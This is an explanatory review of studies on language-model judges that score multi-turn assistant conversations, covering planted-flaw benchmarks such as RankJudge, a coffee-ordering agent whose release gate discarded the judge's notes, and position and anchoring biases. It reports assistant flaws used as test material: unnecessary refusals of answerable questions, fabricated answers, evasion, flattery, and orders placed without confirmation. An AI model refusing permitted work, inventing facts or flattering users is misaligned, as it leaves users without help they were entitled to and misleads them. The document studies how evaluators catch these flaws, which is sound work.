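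A judge can also identify an error but deduct too little for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges with experts in grading students' mathematics. In two of its worked examples, the judge identifies the student's key error and still gives too high a mark. The judges tended to be lenient when a solution had a plausible approach or a correct final answer. These examples are single answers, but a long chat with one bad turn contains even more good material that a judge could weigh against the error.

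Averaging adds to the problem by diluting these failures. *ToolTurns* (2026) compared three ways of producing a simulated user's messages, including one that rewrote the minority of turns that a checker had flagged. The average dialogue scores for all three fell between 0.858 and 0.871.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants flatter their users, bases its score on the worst turn, so later hedging by the assistant does not improve the score. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, assigns the score in a first call. A second call then lists the rules that the assistant broke, but it cannot change the score, even if the first call overlooked a failure. If the first call found nothing wrong, the second has to return an empty list, so the overlooked failure is not recorded either.

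Failures that the judge doesn't record are the hardest to study, because a conversation gets the same high score whether the scoring criteria didn't cover the failure or the judge missed it. Researchers need the judge's notes to tell which happened, but few studies publish them.

### One planted flaw in one of two conversations

Researchers who plant a flaw in a conversation know where it is, so they can check whether a judge found it or only guessed the right verdict. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this principle in *RankJudge*. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same machine-learning paper, biomedical research text or US company's annual report. Exactly one reply in one of the two conversations contains a flaw.

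GPT-5.5 writes both conversations from a turn-by-turn plan. The plan sets out what the user asks and which part of the document the assistant needs. For the worse conversation, it also specifies which turn is flawed and how the flaw will show. The flawed reply must match the other replies in tone and length, and it must not contain a phrase that signals the flaw, such as "stepping outside the scope for a moment".

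GPT-5.5 writes the better and worse conversations in each pair separately but creates the same difficulty in both. If the worse one were a copy of the better one with a single reply changed, a judge could solve the task by looking for the difference. When the flaw is a fabricated answer, the user in both conversations asks something that the document doesn't cover, and the assistant in the better one admits that it doesn't know. Each pair also has one of seven user styles, such as sceptical, misinformed or vague, to vary the conversations.

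| Flaw | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with its own earlier, correct claim, often by changing a qualifier | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a condition that the user set early on, in an otherwise competent reply | 79 |
| Evasion | Gives details around the question without the central answer | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the correct answer in a muddled structure | 30 |
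| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't support | 104 |
| Missing clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to have information that the document contains | 140 |

Only the first two rows, which cover 167 of the 652 pairs (about a quarter), are clearly cross-turn failures. A judge with the document in its prompt can usually recognise the other five types from one user message and the reply, although it sometimes needs an earlier turn to interpret an ambiguous question. *RankJudge* therefore mostly tests whether a judge can find a bad reply, and less often whether it can compare turns.

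GPT-5.5 also checks the pairs, with the intended answer in its prompt. One check is whether the plan makes sense for the document and the type of user. Another is whether the finished conversations follow the plan, with the flaw only in the declared turn. In the last check, the model extracts the factual claims from all the other replies and looks for support for them in the document. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed.

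Disorganised answers were by far the hardest to produce, and 130 of 174 failed the check against the plan. The reply still read clearly if GPT-5.5 rearranged the material only slightly, but rearranging too much tended to drop or distort a fact, which turned the flaw into a different one. In one pair that passed, the user wrongly believes a paper's main novelty was a particular training algorithm. Both assistants give the same three corrections, but the disorganised one begins with a learning rate and puts the main correction in the middle of the paragraph.

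The researchers then removed 118 pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed, because such pairs can't help rank judges. They read 120 of the remaining pairs themselves and discarded 17 (14%) whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. Finally, they cut the hardest 5% of pairs, where bad labels were most common. Of the 34 pairs in this final cut, 23 concerned missing clarification. Some bad labels probably remain among the unread pairs. The cleaning also removes genuine flaws that no judge can find, which makes the remaining pairs less useful for studying blind spots.

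### The conversation, the turn and the type

A judge reads two conversations and a document. To get credit, it must correctly name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw in the other one, and the type of flaw. A random guess picks the better conversation half the time, but in a three-turn conversation it has only a 1 in 42 chance of getting all three right.

In one example, a user reading about an image-generation method asks whether "those little indicator things" in the training procedure are learned or just picked. The assistant explains how the method sets them, then says it can't determine whether they are part of backpropagation, the step in which a network learns from its errors. The paper states that they are not. The paper prints excerpts from six judges' answers to this pair, and all six chose the right conversation and turn. Five called the flaw an unnecessary refusal.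 The sixth, gpt-oss-20b, called it evasion and got no credit because the label didn't match, although its reading is defensible.

Another pair concerns the annual report of Monsanto, a seed and chemicals company. The user asks how the risks of its two divisions connect, and the flawed reply mentions competition, patents and foreign sales without explaining the connection. Of 21 judges, 17 chose the right conversation, but only 13 got everything right. GPT-5.5 named the correct turn number and type of flaw but picked the wrong conversation, so it was criticising a reply in the sound one. A benchmark that scored turn numbers separately would have marked its turn number as correct.

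Tang and colleagues report the results as Elo ratings, treating each judge's attempt at a pair as a match that the judge wins if it gets all three parts right and otherwise loses. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1867 and Gemini 3 Flash with 1724. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, came fourth and sixth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fifth. Claude Opus 4.7 was eleventh with 1510, and gpt-oss-20b was last with 762.

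These ratings are not detection rates, and Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge* page for the project describes them as meaningful only as a ranking. The underlying model does allow a rough translation, though, because the pairs have ratings too. If R(judge) and R(pair) are the two ratings, the chance that the judge gets everything right is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(pair) − R(judge)) / 400))

The median rating was 1525 for pairs with a missing clarification, the hardest type, and 849 for both fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals, the easiest. The formula gives these estimates:

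| Judge | Rank | Typical missing clarification | Typical fabrication or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 1% | 38% |

The percentages come from a fitted model and apply only to pairs that remained after cleaning, so they can't be used to estimate a judge's accuracy on a developer's own transcripts. They do show how much a result depends on the kind of flaw. The middle-ranked judge finds almost every typical refusal, but only about half of the typical missing clarifications.

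Turn-local failures were not consistently easier to detect than cross-turn failures in this test. The two hardest types, missing clarification and disorganised answers, are both largely turn-local, while contradictions and forgotten instructions were of intermediate difficulty. A judge can see a refusal in the text and check a fabrication against the document, but to spot a missing clarification it has to work out which question the assistant should have asked.

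The one conversation that the paper prints in full is also short, with only three turns. A contradiction across three turns may be much easier to find than one across thirty. The paper does not break down the results by the flaw's position, so it can't show whether judges miss flaws in the middle of a conversation more often than at the beginning or end.

### Evasion as the default answer

Weak judges used one label far too often. The lowest-ranked judge applied "evasion" to nearly 60% of the pairs, 41.6 percentage points more than the true share of about 17%. The weakest judges underused "missing clarification" by about 15 points and "unnecessary refusal" by about 18. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type.

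"Evasion" is a convenient default label because it fits almost any unsatisfactory reply. An assistant that refuses to answer, misreads an ambiguous question or buries the main point has, in a loose sense, avoided the question. A judge that defaults to it also gets some undeserved credit when the flaw really is evasion, as on the Monsanto pair, where gpt-oss-20b was right on all three counts.

Weak judges were worse at finding the right conversation and turn, as well as at telling the types of failure apart. Tang and colleagues suggest that the weakest judges differ from the best in telling the types apart, not in detecting failures, but their results only partly support this. When they recalculated the ratings without the type, the gaps between judges shrank but the order hardly changed (Kendall's τ = 0.895, or about 11 of 210 pairs of judges in a different order).

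When a judge detects a failure but mislabels its type, the error matters less to a developer than a missed failure, but it can still waste a good deal of work. If a judge labels most failures as evasion, the developer may train the assistant to answer more directly. This will make the assistant worse if its actual fault was answering when it should have asked a question first.

### Four new prompts and a second generator

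Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh, which surprised the researchers because it was the leading Claude model when they ran the test and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 ranked higher. They studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts. One added hints for distinguishing evasion from missing clarification and self-contradiction. Another required the judge to compare two or three candidate failure types before choosing. The other two kept that comparison and added either decision rules or five diagnostic questions, such as whether the reply conflicts with anything the assistant wrote earlier. None of the four prompts raised Opus 4.7's accuracy to the level that Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 reached with the original prompt.

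The researchers conclude that a better prompt can't make up for a weaker model, and recommend switching judges instead. That is sensible advice for someone with several models to choose from, but the experiment tested too narrow a range of prompts to support such a broad conclusion. All four prompts mainly helped the judge classify a flaw, and none made it check each reply in turn against the earlier ones.

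If Opus 4.7 answered too quickly, as the researchers suggest, the obvious next experiment is to make it think longer, but they don't report one. Opus 4.7 adjusts how long it thinks, and the researchers left this setting at its default for every judge. It used an average of 549 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per pair, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thinking longer wouldn't necessarily help, though, since several middle-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per pair.

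GPT-5.5, which came second, had also written and checked all the conversations. The researchers repeated the test on a smaller scale with Opus 4.7 as the writer, which left 107 usable pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order (τ = 0.906), so the effect was confined to the model that wrote the conversations.

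Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the cause is probably that a model uses the same criteria to write flaws and to detect them. If Opus 4.7 associates evasive replies with certain features, it will write flaws with those features and later identify them by the same features. A preference for the model's own style can't explain the result, because the same model wrote both conversations in every pair.

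The second test also weakens the case that Opus 4.7 had reached the limit of its ability. With the original prompt, it ranked third out of 21 on conversations it had written itself. Neither position is a neutral measure of its skill. Tests of this kind should exclude the model that wrote the conversations from the ranking, or use several writers.

### When nobody promises a flaw

The main prompt states that the worse conversation has exactly one problematic reply, and it defines all seven types of problem. This removes the hardest part of ordinary use, where a developer's judge isn't told how many faults a transcript contains, if any, and has no sound conversation to compare it with. Requiring the judge to name a flaw also keeps it searching until it finds a candidate, when it could otherwise report "no problems" after a quick reading. Because every pair contains a flaw, the test can't measure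 false alarms on sound conversations.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real conditions, the researchers used 100 pairs and asked each judge to score one conversation at a time from 1 to 10. The prompt allowed for a conversation with no flaws, but it still listed the seven types of flaw and ruled out more than one flawed reply. Its scoring guide reserved 10 for a flawless conversation and set 4 to 6 for one clear but moderate flaw. A judge that found the flaw and followed the guide would therefore score the two conversations at least 4 points apart.

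Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap was more than 4 points. For the weakest three judges it was less than 1, so a developer using one of those three would hardly see a difference between a sound conversation and one with a definite fault. The ranking of the judges also differed somewhat between the two methods (Spearman correlation 0.81), so a judge that is good at picking the better of two conversations is not necessarily good at scoring one alone.

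A small gap can mean that the judge missed the flaw, or that it found the flaw but deducted too little. The prompt also asks the judge whether the conversation is flawed. Comparing that answer with the score would show which happened, but the published results include only the scores.

### An ordering agent that passed every test

Failures in real products are messier than planted flaws. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an assistant that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The assistant searches the menu, edits the cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms. A program generated test conversations of five to nine user messages, covering situations such as a large group order, a dietary restriction or a cancellation.

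A judge rated each test conversation as pass or fail on three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalising the service. It could also add a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate, an automatic check that can block a new version, gave a verdict on each conversation. People then read the full transcripts, including the assistant's calls to the menu and cart, and recorded what had gone wrong.

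In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring patterns of failure, of which the automatic system had caught two (22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 separate defects, none of which the system had reported (0%, with an upper confidence limit of 14%). The paper's title comes from a looser estimate of about 18%, pooled over several batches.

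The researchers also sorted typical failures by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see:

| Failure | What a reader needs to see | How often the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, such as "~17% of orders" | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Invented price or total | One turn and the cart data | Low |
| Invented cart contents, or items added unasked | Several turns | Low |
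| Order placed without a clear confirmation, or a confirmation that has no effect | Several turns | Very low |
| Escalation that stays in force after the user writes "never mind" | The whole conversation | Almost never |
| "Confirm my order" no longer linked to the right proposal | The whole conversation | Almost never |

As an example of the last row, suppose a customer asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally asks the assistant to confirm the order it proposed three messages earlier. If the assistant has since lost the proposal or changed the price, its final reply may still look normal.

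The table agrees with the reasoning about turn-local and cross-turn failures, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the right-hand column contains verbal ratings without counts. The researchers describe the turn-local failures as caught, or at least easy to match with a simple text pattern, so "medium" may partly reflect what a system could catch. The invented price appears in a single reply, but a judge can't recognise it without comparing it with the cart, so distance between turns is not the only obstacle.

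### What the judge wrote down

The figure of 0 out of 23 describes the release gate, which didn't use the judge's scores, so it doesn't show that the judge detected nothing. The gate blocked a release only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, so a conversation could fail all three of the judge's criteria and still pass.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125 (57%), but none of these notes led to a failed verdict. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes concerned confirmations or the contents of the cart, which are mostly cross-turn issues. The judge had no criterion for either, and 113 of the 114 were recorded as failures of brand voice. In one such scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy they have just remembered, and tells the assistant to confirm anyway. The danger is that the assistant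 places the order without checking it for dairy, which has nothing to do with the brand's tone.

The same mismatch appears across all 30 patterns that the reviewers confirmed in their batches. The rubric had no category for half of them, which concerned the state of the order, protective rules such as the confirmation step, recovery from a problem, or safety. Even if the gate had been connected, a developer would have received a long list of complaints about tone.

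The two headline figures also measure different things. Judging by the conversation numbers, the batch with two catches out of nine is the first 31 conversations of the batch in which the gate passed all 100. So the two catches can't have been failed verdicts. They probably came from a log of conversations that scored low on at least one of the judge's criteria. The paper places the 23 defects in such a log too, so the judge's scores may have helped to identify some of the failures that the gate reportedly missed.

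Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects but that the rubric and the gate discard what it finds. The system's own records clearly show observations being discarded after the judge notes them, but it is less certain how many were real defects, because no one reports how many of the 125 notes were correct. In another part of the study, two people independently read 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found a defect in 15 and the other in 9, which made 16 different conversations (20%) between them. If those 80 resemble the 220, a judge that flags 57% of conversations is raising many false alarms. A gate that relied on unchecked notes could then have blocked releases unnecessarily.

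The same double reading shows that the human judgments are uncertain. The two readers agreed on 90% of the conversations (κ = 0.61), but only 8 of the 16 defective ones were recognised by both. The figure of 0 out of 23 depends on a single analyst. A more thorough review might have confirmed more defects, which would change the percentages.

The study also covers only one product for one brand, which limits how far its result applies elsewhere. Its three authors work at Lumivate, the company behind the project, so the people who defined and confirmed the failures were not independent of the system. However, the company had little to gain from publishing its own gate's failures, and an outsider could hardly have compared the internal notes with the gate's verdicts. The test program favoured situations that strain the assistant's memory of the order, so ordinary customers would probably produce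 a larger share of turn-local failures. The paper doesn't name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether a newer one would do better.

The study is therefore good evidence that an evaluation can lose failures after the judge has written them down, which a test of the judge alone would never show. It does little to support a general rule that judges catch one failure in five. It also shows that when such a gate reports a failure rate of zero, the true rate cannot be estimated from that result, even with the statistical corrections that work for other judges.

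Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing criteria to the rubric and giving the judge a record of how the cart and the open proposal change from turn to turn. They predict that new criteria alone would help the judge correctly label failures it already notices but find few new ones that span several turns. They leave testing this to others.

*RealWorldShop* (2026) tests shopping assistants using a judge that scores, among other things, how well the assistant tracks the state of the conversation and whether it adapts when the customer changes a requirement. Three people scored 150 sessions with the same rubric. The judge's quadratic weighted κ with their combined ratings was 0.86 for tracking the state and 0.89 for changed requirements, the two highest values among the eight criteria. Judges can evidently agree with people about matters that span several turns when the rubric asks about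 them directly. However, the assistants, customers and judges differ from those in the coffee study, and if failures are rare, a judge can miss them and still agree closely with people over all sessions.

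## Whether the order of events changes the score

Even a judge that finds every fault in a conversation has to weight each turn to produce an overall score. A judge with a recency bias gives the last turns more weight than their importance justifies, so two chatbots that make the same mistake at different points will get different scores. The test with one planted flaw per pair of conversations can't reveal this bias, because the researchers didn't break down their results by the flaw's position.

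### Recency bias as weights on turns

A judge that reads a transcript and writes one number doesn't calculate a weighted mean, but its scores may behave as if it did. Suppose the last of n turns has a weight of 1, and each earlier turn has r times the weight of the turn after it:

wₜ = r^(n − t)

With r = 1, all turns count equally. With r = 0.7 and ten turns, the last turn carries 31% of the total weight and the first five together carry 14%.

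Take the ten-turn conversation used earlier, in which nine replies score 9 and one scores 2. The bad reply lowers the score by 7 points times its share of the total weight:

S = 9 − 7 · wₜ / (w₁ + … + w₁₀)

With r = 0.7, a bad reply at turn 5 gives a score of 9 − 7 × 0.168 / 3.24 = 8.64. The same reply at turn 10 gives 9 − 7 / 3.24 = 6.84.

| Weight of each turn relative to the next | Bad reply at turn 1 | Bad reply at turn 5 | Bad reply at turn 10 |
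|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 8.30 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| 0.9 | 8.58 | 8.37 | 7.93 |
| 0.7 | 8.91 | 8.64 | 6.84 |

Rounding widens the difference. A judge that has to give a whole number would round 6.84 to 7 and 8.64 to 9, which is also the score of a conversation with no bad reply.

### When the end deserves more weight

Late turns sometimes matter more. Suppose the assistant recommends the oven recipe on turn 2, the user objects, and on turn 3 the assistant apologises and gives a microwave recipe. The user leaves with a lunch they can cook. If the assistant gives the microwave recipe first and then replaces it with the oven recipe, the user leaves with nothing usable. The two conversations contain the same good and bad replies, so an unweighted mean gives them the same score, but the first is clearly better. A judge that scores the first higher is accounting for the repair, which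 is not a bias.

A correction doesn't always undo the damage, though. The user may already have taken the wrong dose of a medicine, for example. An early mistake can also do more harm than a late one. If the assistant misreads the number of guests on turn 1, it may base every later quantity on the wrong number.

Benchmarks have different rules for how the order of events affects the score. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, grades only the final reply. *FIGS* instead scores a conversation by its worst turn, and a lapse gets the worst mark if the assistant repeats it after the user has restated the concern.

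Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, start from a third view, citing earlier work that says the first turns do most to shape how people perceive a conversation. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores every turn, and a formula then gives the first two turns a weight of 0.10 each and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the others. In a ten-turn conversation, this makes all the weights equal. In a six-turn conversation, the last four turns get 0.20 each, so the early turns count half as much as the late ones, even though the formula is meant to reflect their importance. The ranking of the assistants stayed stable when the researchers tried 0.05 and 0.15 for the first two turns.

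*DistressBench* tested an alternative to its rule. When it credited the assistant for meeting a criterion at any turn, 13.5% more criteria counted as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from κ = 0.81 to 0.61. But the clinicians were told to grade the final turn, so the comparison shows that the scoring followed the same rule they did. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the rule is right.

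*DistressBench* also found that clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed hardly better than chance (Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.03), even on conversations where they agreed reasonably well about the final turn (κ = 0.64). The researchers withdrew their analysis of how replies got worse from turn to turn. Turn weights are hard to check against human opinion when experts can't agree on which turns were bad, because nobody can then calculate how much each bad turn should lower the score.

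### How people weigh the turns

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, measured the weights that people use. Paid raters chatted with one of four chatbots until it had replied six times, and marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these. At the end, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar questions. The researchers then fitted a linear regression that predicts the final rating from the six sets of marks:

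final rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

Here xₜ is the average mark for reply t, and bₜ measures how strongly that mark is associated with the final rating. The coefficients were generally larger for later replies. Smith and colleagues suggest that the raters remembered the most recent turns best, which they call "a possible recency bias".

An order effect is only one possible explanation, and at least two others fit. Every chat began with the rater typing "Hi!", so the first reply was usually a greeting, which a rater could reasonably give little weight. The mark for the sixth reply may also reflect earlier turns, because by then the rater knows whether the chatbot has been repeating itself and may mark it down for that. The regression would attribute the whole effect to turn 6. The sample was also modest, at roughly 70 conversations per chatbot.

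In a separate test in the same study, the weight given to the first turn decided which of two closely matched chatbots came out ahead. At every turn, raters chose between replies from a large and a small version of BlenderBot. They preferred the large one in 48% of choices over all six turns, but in 52% when the researchers left out the first turn. The large version seldom opened with "Hi" or "Hello", which seems to be why it lost the first turn. With a few hundred choices, neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

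Even if the raters had a true recency bias, a judge with the same bias could have it for a different reason. According to the psychological studies that Smith and colleagues review, people give extra weight to both the beginning and the end of a series, and the end has more influence when they judge immediately, while the last items are fresh. The raters in this experiment judged immediately. A language model has the full transcript in its prompt and doesn't have to recall it, so any extra weight it gives to the end must come from how it processes long text or from the human ratings in its training.

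The human result still matters for testing judges. If a developer checks a judge against ratings that users gave at the end of a chat, a judge that favours the last turns will match those ratings better than one that weighs all turns evenly. This check is fine for choosing a judge to predict how satisfied users will say they are, but poor for choosing one that should detect a dangerous answer on turn 3.

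### One unsafe message at every position

The closest thing to a direct test of judges comes from research on voice assistants. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) took 100 harmless dialogues of 3 to 10 messages (which they call turns), written by pairs of language models. GPT-4o then rewrote one message at a time to include unsafe content, such as harassment or deception, at one of five severity levels. Doing this for every message produced 24,000 dialogues, each with one unsafe message at a known position. The judges read a transcript, listened to a synthetic recording, or did both, and gave the whole dialogue one safety score from 0 to 1.

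The researchers measured a judge's sensitivity as the average fall in its score at the severity level where that fall was smallest. For each of the eight dialogue lengths, they calculated the absolute difference between the judge's sensitivity to an unsafe last message and to an unsafe first message, then averaged these differences.

| Judge and input | Sensitivity, all positions | Average gap between last and first message |
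|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, transcript | 0.457 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio, transcript and recording | 0.231 | 0.294 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the position of the unsafe message mattered a great deal. A gap of 0.31 could mean, for example, that the score fell by 0.6 when the message was at one end of the dialogue and by 0.3 when it was at the other. Qwen2-Audio hardly reacted to position when it read the transcript, but reacted strongly when it also received the recording. Position bias therefore depends on the form of the input as well as on the model. (A second table in the paper puts Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity to transcripts at about zero. If that figure is the right one, the small gap means little, because a judge that doesn't react to unsafe messages can't react to where they are.)

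These averages ignore the sign of the gap, so they don't show whether the start or the end of the conversation had the greater effect. Ivry and Watanabe mention extra weight on recent messages as one possible cause, but a judge that reacted most to the first message would get the same figure. Taking absolute values also makes random variation look like bias, and with 100 dialogues spread over eight lengths, each length has only about a dozen. GPT-4o wrote a new unsafe message to fit each position, so the text changes along with the position. Both judges have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the models a developer would choose in late 2026.

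Other evidence suggests that instructions can change which events a judge focuses on. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes judges that had to name the decisive step in failed runs by AI agents. In one set of 39 failures, the correct answer was usually the point where the agent gave up, on average 87% of the way through the run. GPT-4o tended to look for an earlier root cause, the opposite of favouring recent events. When the researchers told an open-weight judge which convention they were using, its average answer on the same set moved from 28% to 73% of the way through. Its accuracy roughly doubled, though always naming the last step still did better. Assigning blame is different from weighing turns in a score, but the result shows that a judge's apparent preference for early or late events can depend heavily on whether the prompt explains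 what counts as the decisive step.

A judge may also give little weight to the order of messages. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (2026), judges still preferred GPT-style conversations after the researchers shuffled the messages.

Some papers on judges use "recency bias" for effects that don't concern the position of a turn. In *The Silent Judge*, it means that GPT-4o and another model preferred an answer labelled as written in 2025 to one labelled 1950. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, uses it for the effect of the order of criteria in a rubric. Scores for clarity were about 3.5% lower when the judge assessed clarity last. The order of criteria could affect any judge that scores several of them in one call.

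### Position effects in long texts

There is much more research on whether models can find a fact in a long text. In the best-known pattern, "lost in the middle", a model answers questions better when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of its input than when it is in between. Newer models still show this pattern in some settings. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested how well models use a person's long history of activity. Once the history reached about 400,000 tokens, every model and configuration did worse when the relevant information was in the middle. Giving the models a separate, larger memory did not simply remove this effect.

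Models vary, however, in which end of the text they favour. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) defines a "recency gap" as recall of facts near the question minus recall of facts at the opening. In large models reading ordinary text, the gap usually favours the recent end, but the paper reports a case where it favours the opening. *Lost at the End* (2026) also found an advantage for earlier material when models answered questions about images using a list of retrieved passages. Accuracy was 45.2% with the right passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. A larger model with 32 billion parameters gained more than 8 points at the middle and last positions but under 3 at the first, which reduced the difference but did not remove it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises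 earlier work in which the direction depended on the model, the length of the text and the task.

These findings make position effects in judges likely, but they don't predict the direction or size of those effects. A typical chat is also far shorter than 400,000 tokens. In retrieval tests, the question specifies what to find, whereas a judge has to detect problems without a hint. The judge then has to decide how many points to deduct, which retrieval tests don't measure.

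### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would move the same flaw through a conversation and leave everything else unchanged. *Mixing Matters* (2026) uses this design for question answering. For each question, the researchers built ten prompts from the same ten documents and moved only the one containing the answer. They also ran prompts without that document, to see how often the model guessed correctly, and prompts with only that document, to check that the model could answer at all.

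For judges, the movable piece would be one complete turn that makes sense anywhere in the conversation. In a long chat about lunches, it could be a request to convert 250 grams to ounces. One version of the turn has the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers would insert each version at ten positions in, say, 100 conversations of 20 turns, and have the judge score every transcript five times. That takes 10,000 calls per judge. The result of interest is the penalty at each position:

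D(t) = score with the correct turn at t − score with the wrong turn at t

Subtracting the score with the correct turn removes any effect of the interruption itself. If the judge's scores behave like a weighted mean, D(t) is proportional to the weight of turn t. Plotted against t, D(t) would be flat under equal weights, rise towards the end under recency bias, and form a U shape under "lost in the middle". With the example weights above and a reply that is 7 points worse, the penalty in a ten-turn conversation would be 0.36 at turn 5 and 2.16 at turn 10, compared with 0.70 at every turn under equal weights.

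In a separate call, the judge should also list every fault it finds, so that the researchers can tell whether it missed an error or gave it too little weight. If it lists the wrong conversion less often when it appears in the middle of the conversation, shorter inputs might help. If it lists the error equally often in every position but deducts more for it at the end, a clearer rubric might help.

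A wrong conversion is a failure within a single turn. To test a failure that spans turns, such as a contradiction, the researchers would have to vary both the position of the later turn and its distance from the earlier one. They would also need a version in which the assistant corrects its mistake, and human ratings of the same transcripts. Without those ratings, a rising line would show that the judge gives more weight to the end of the conversation, but not that it gives the end too much weight.

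### The judge's own earlier verdicts

Order can also affect scores when a judge rates turns one after another in a single session. When it rates turn 6, its prompt contains its own verdicts on turns 1 to 5. If those verdicts raise or lower the next one, the same reply can get a different score after a series of good turns than after a series of bad ones.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested something similar with 12 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They answered each question in a fresh session, and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly mixed.

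On average, the history moved the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, question and history, though some of these changes would have happened by chance, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. The effect was more than twice as strong on questions where a model gave inconsistent answers even without a history. A judge is therefore least stable on borderline replies, where developers need it most.

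The five-point average understates the shifts in the separate conditions, which were about 11 points after a mostly "no" history, 5 after a mostly "yes" history and 10 after a mixed one. The shift after mostly "yes" has the opposite sign to the other two, so it partly cancels them in the average. The direction of the effect is unclear. By the paper's formula and worked examples, a history of "no" made "no" less likely, but its text describes a drift towards "no", so only the size of the effect is safe to use.

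The shift was about the same after 5 earlier questions as after 50. If this holds for conversations, a judge in a running session is affected almost from the start, and restarting the session every 20 turns would not help much. Temkit didn't test histories of fewer than five questions, so the full effect could appear after as little as one verdict.

The paper also concludes that the position of the earlier verdicts doesn't matter, but its experiment leaves that question open. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B reviewed code after 50 earlier questions. In five of these the answer was "no", and the other 45 had a balanced mix. The shift was between 0.36 and 0.39 whether the five came first, last or spread out. Elsewhere in the paper, a fully balanced history of 50 questions shifted the same two models by 0.30 and 0.45 on the same code, an average of about 0.38. The five extra "no" answers apparently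 added nothing, so moving them could hardly have made a difference.

When a further control made the 50 earlier questions factual, such as asking for the capital of France, the shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier judging, and a smaller part came from having a long history.

People who see an arbitrary number before making an estimate tend to estimate close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in judges' numerical scores. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was random and always below 4, so it carried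 no information about the text.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's scores fell by only 0.03 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's showed no clear change, so larger models were not reliably less affected.

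It is less certain that the prior score itself acted as an anchor. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 nearly always gave a 5 without the extra information and a 4 with it, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. The judge may have treated "revision" and "prior score" as signs that the text had failed before. On a summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, which looks like anchoring. Separating the two explanations would require a prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place, which the study did not include.

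Telling the judge to disregard earlier scores had mixed results. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with this warning, and by 0.63 when it had to reason step by step first. The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 had to label marketing messages by whether they broke content rules, rather than give scores. Showing it a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy on 219 messages from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label.

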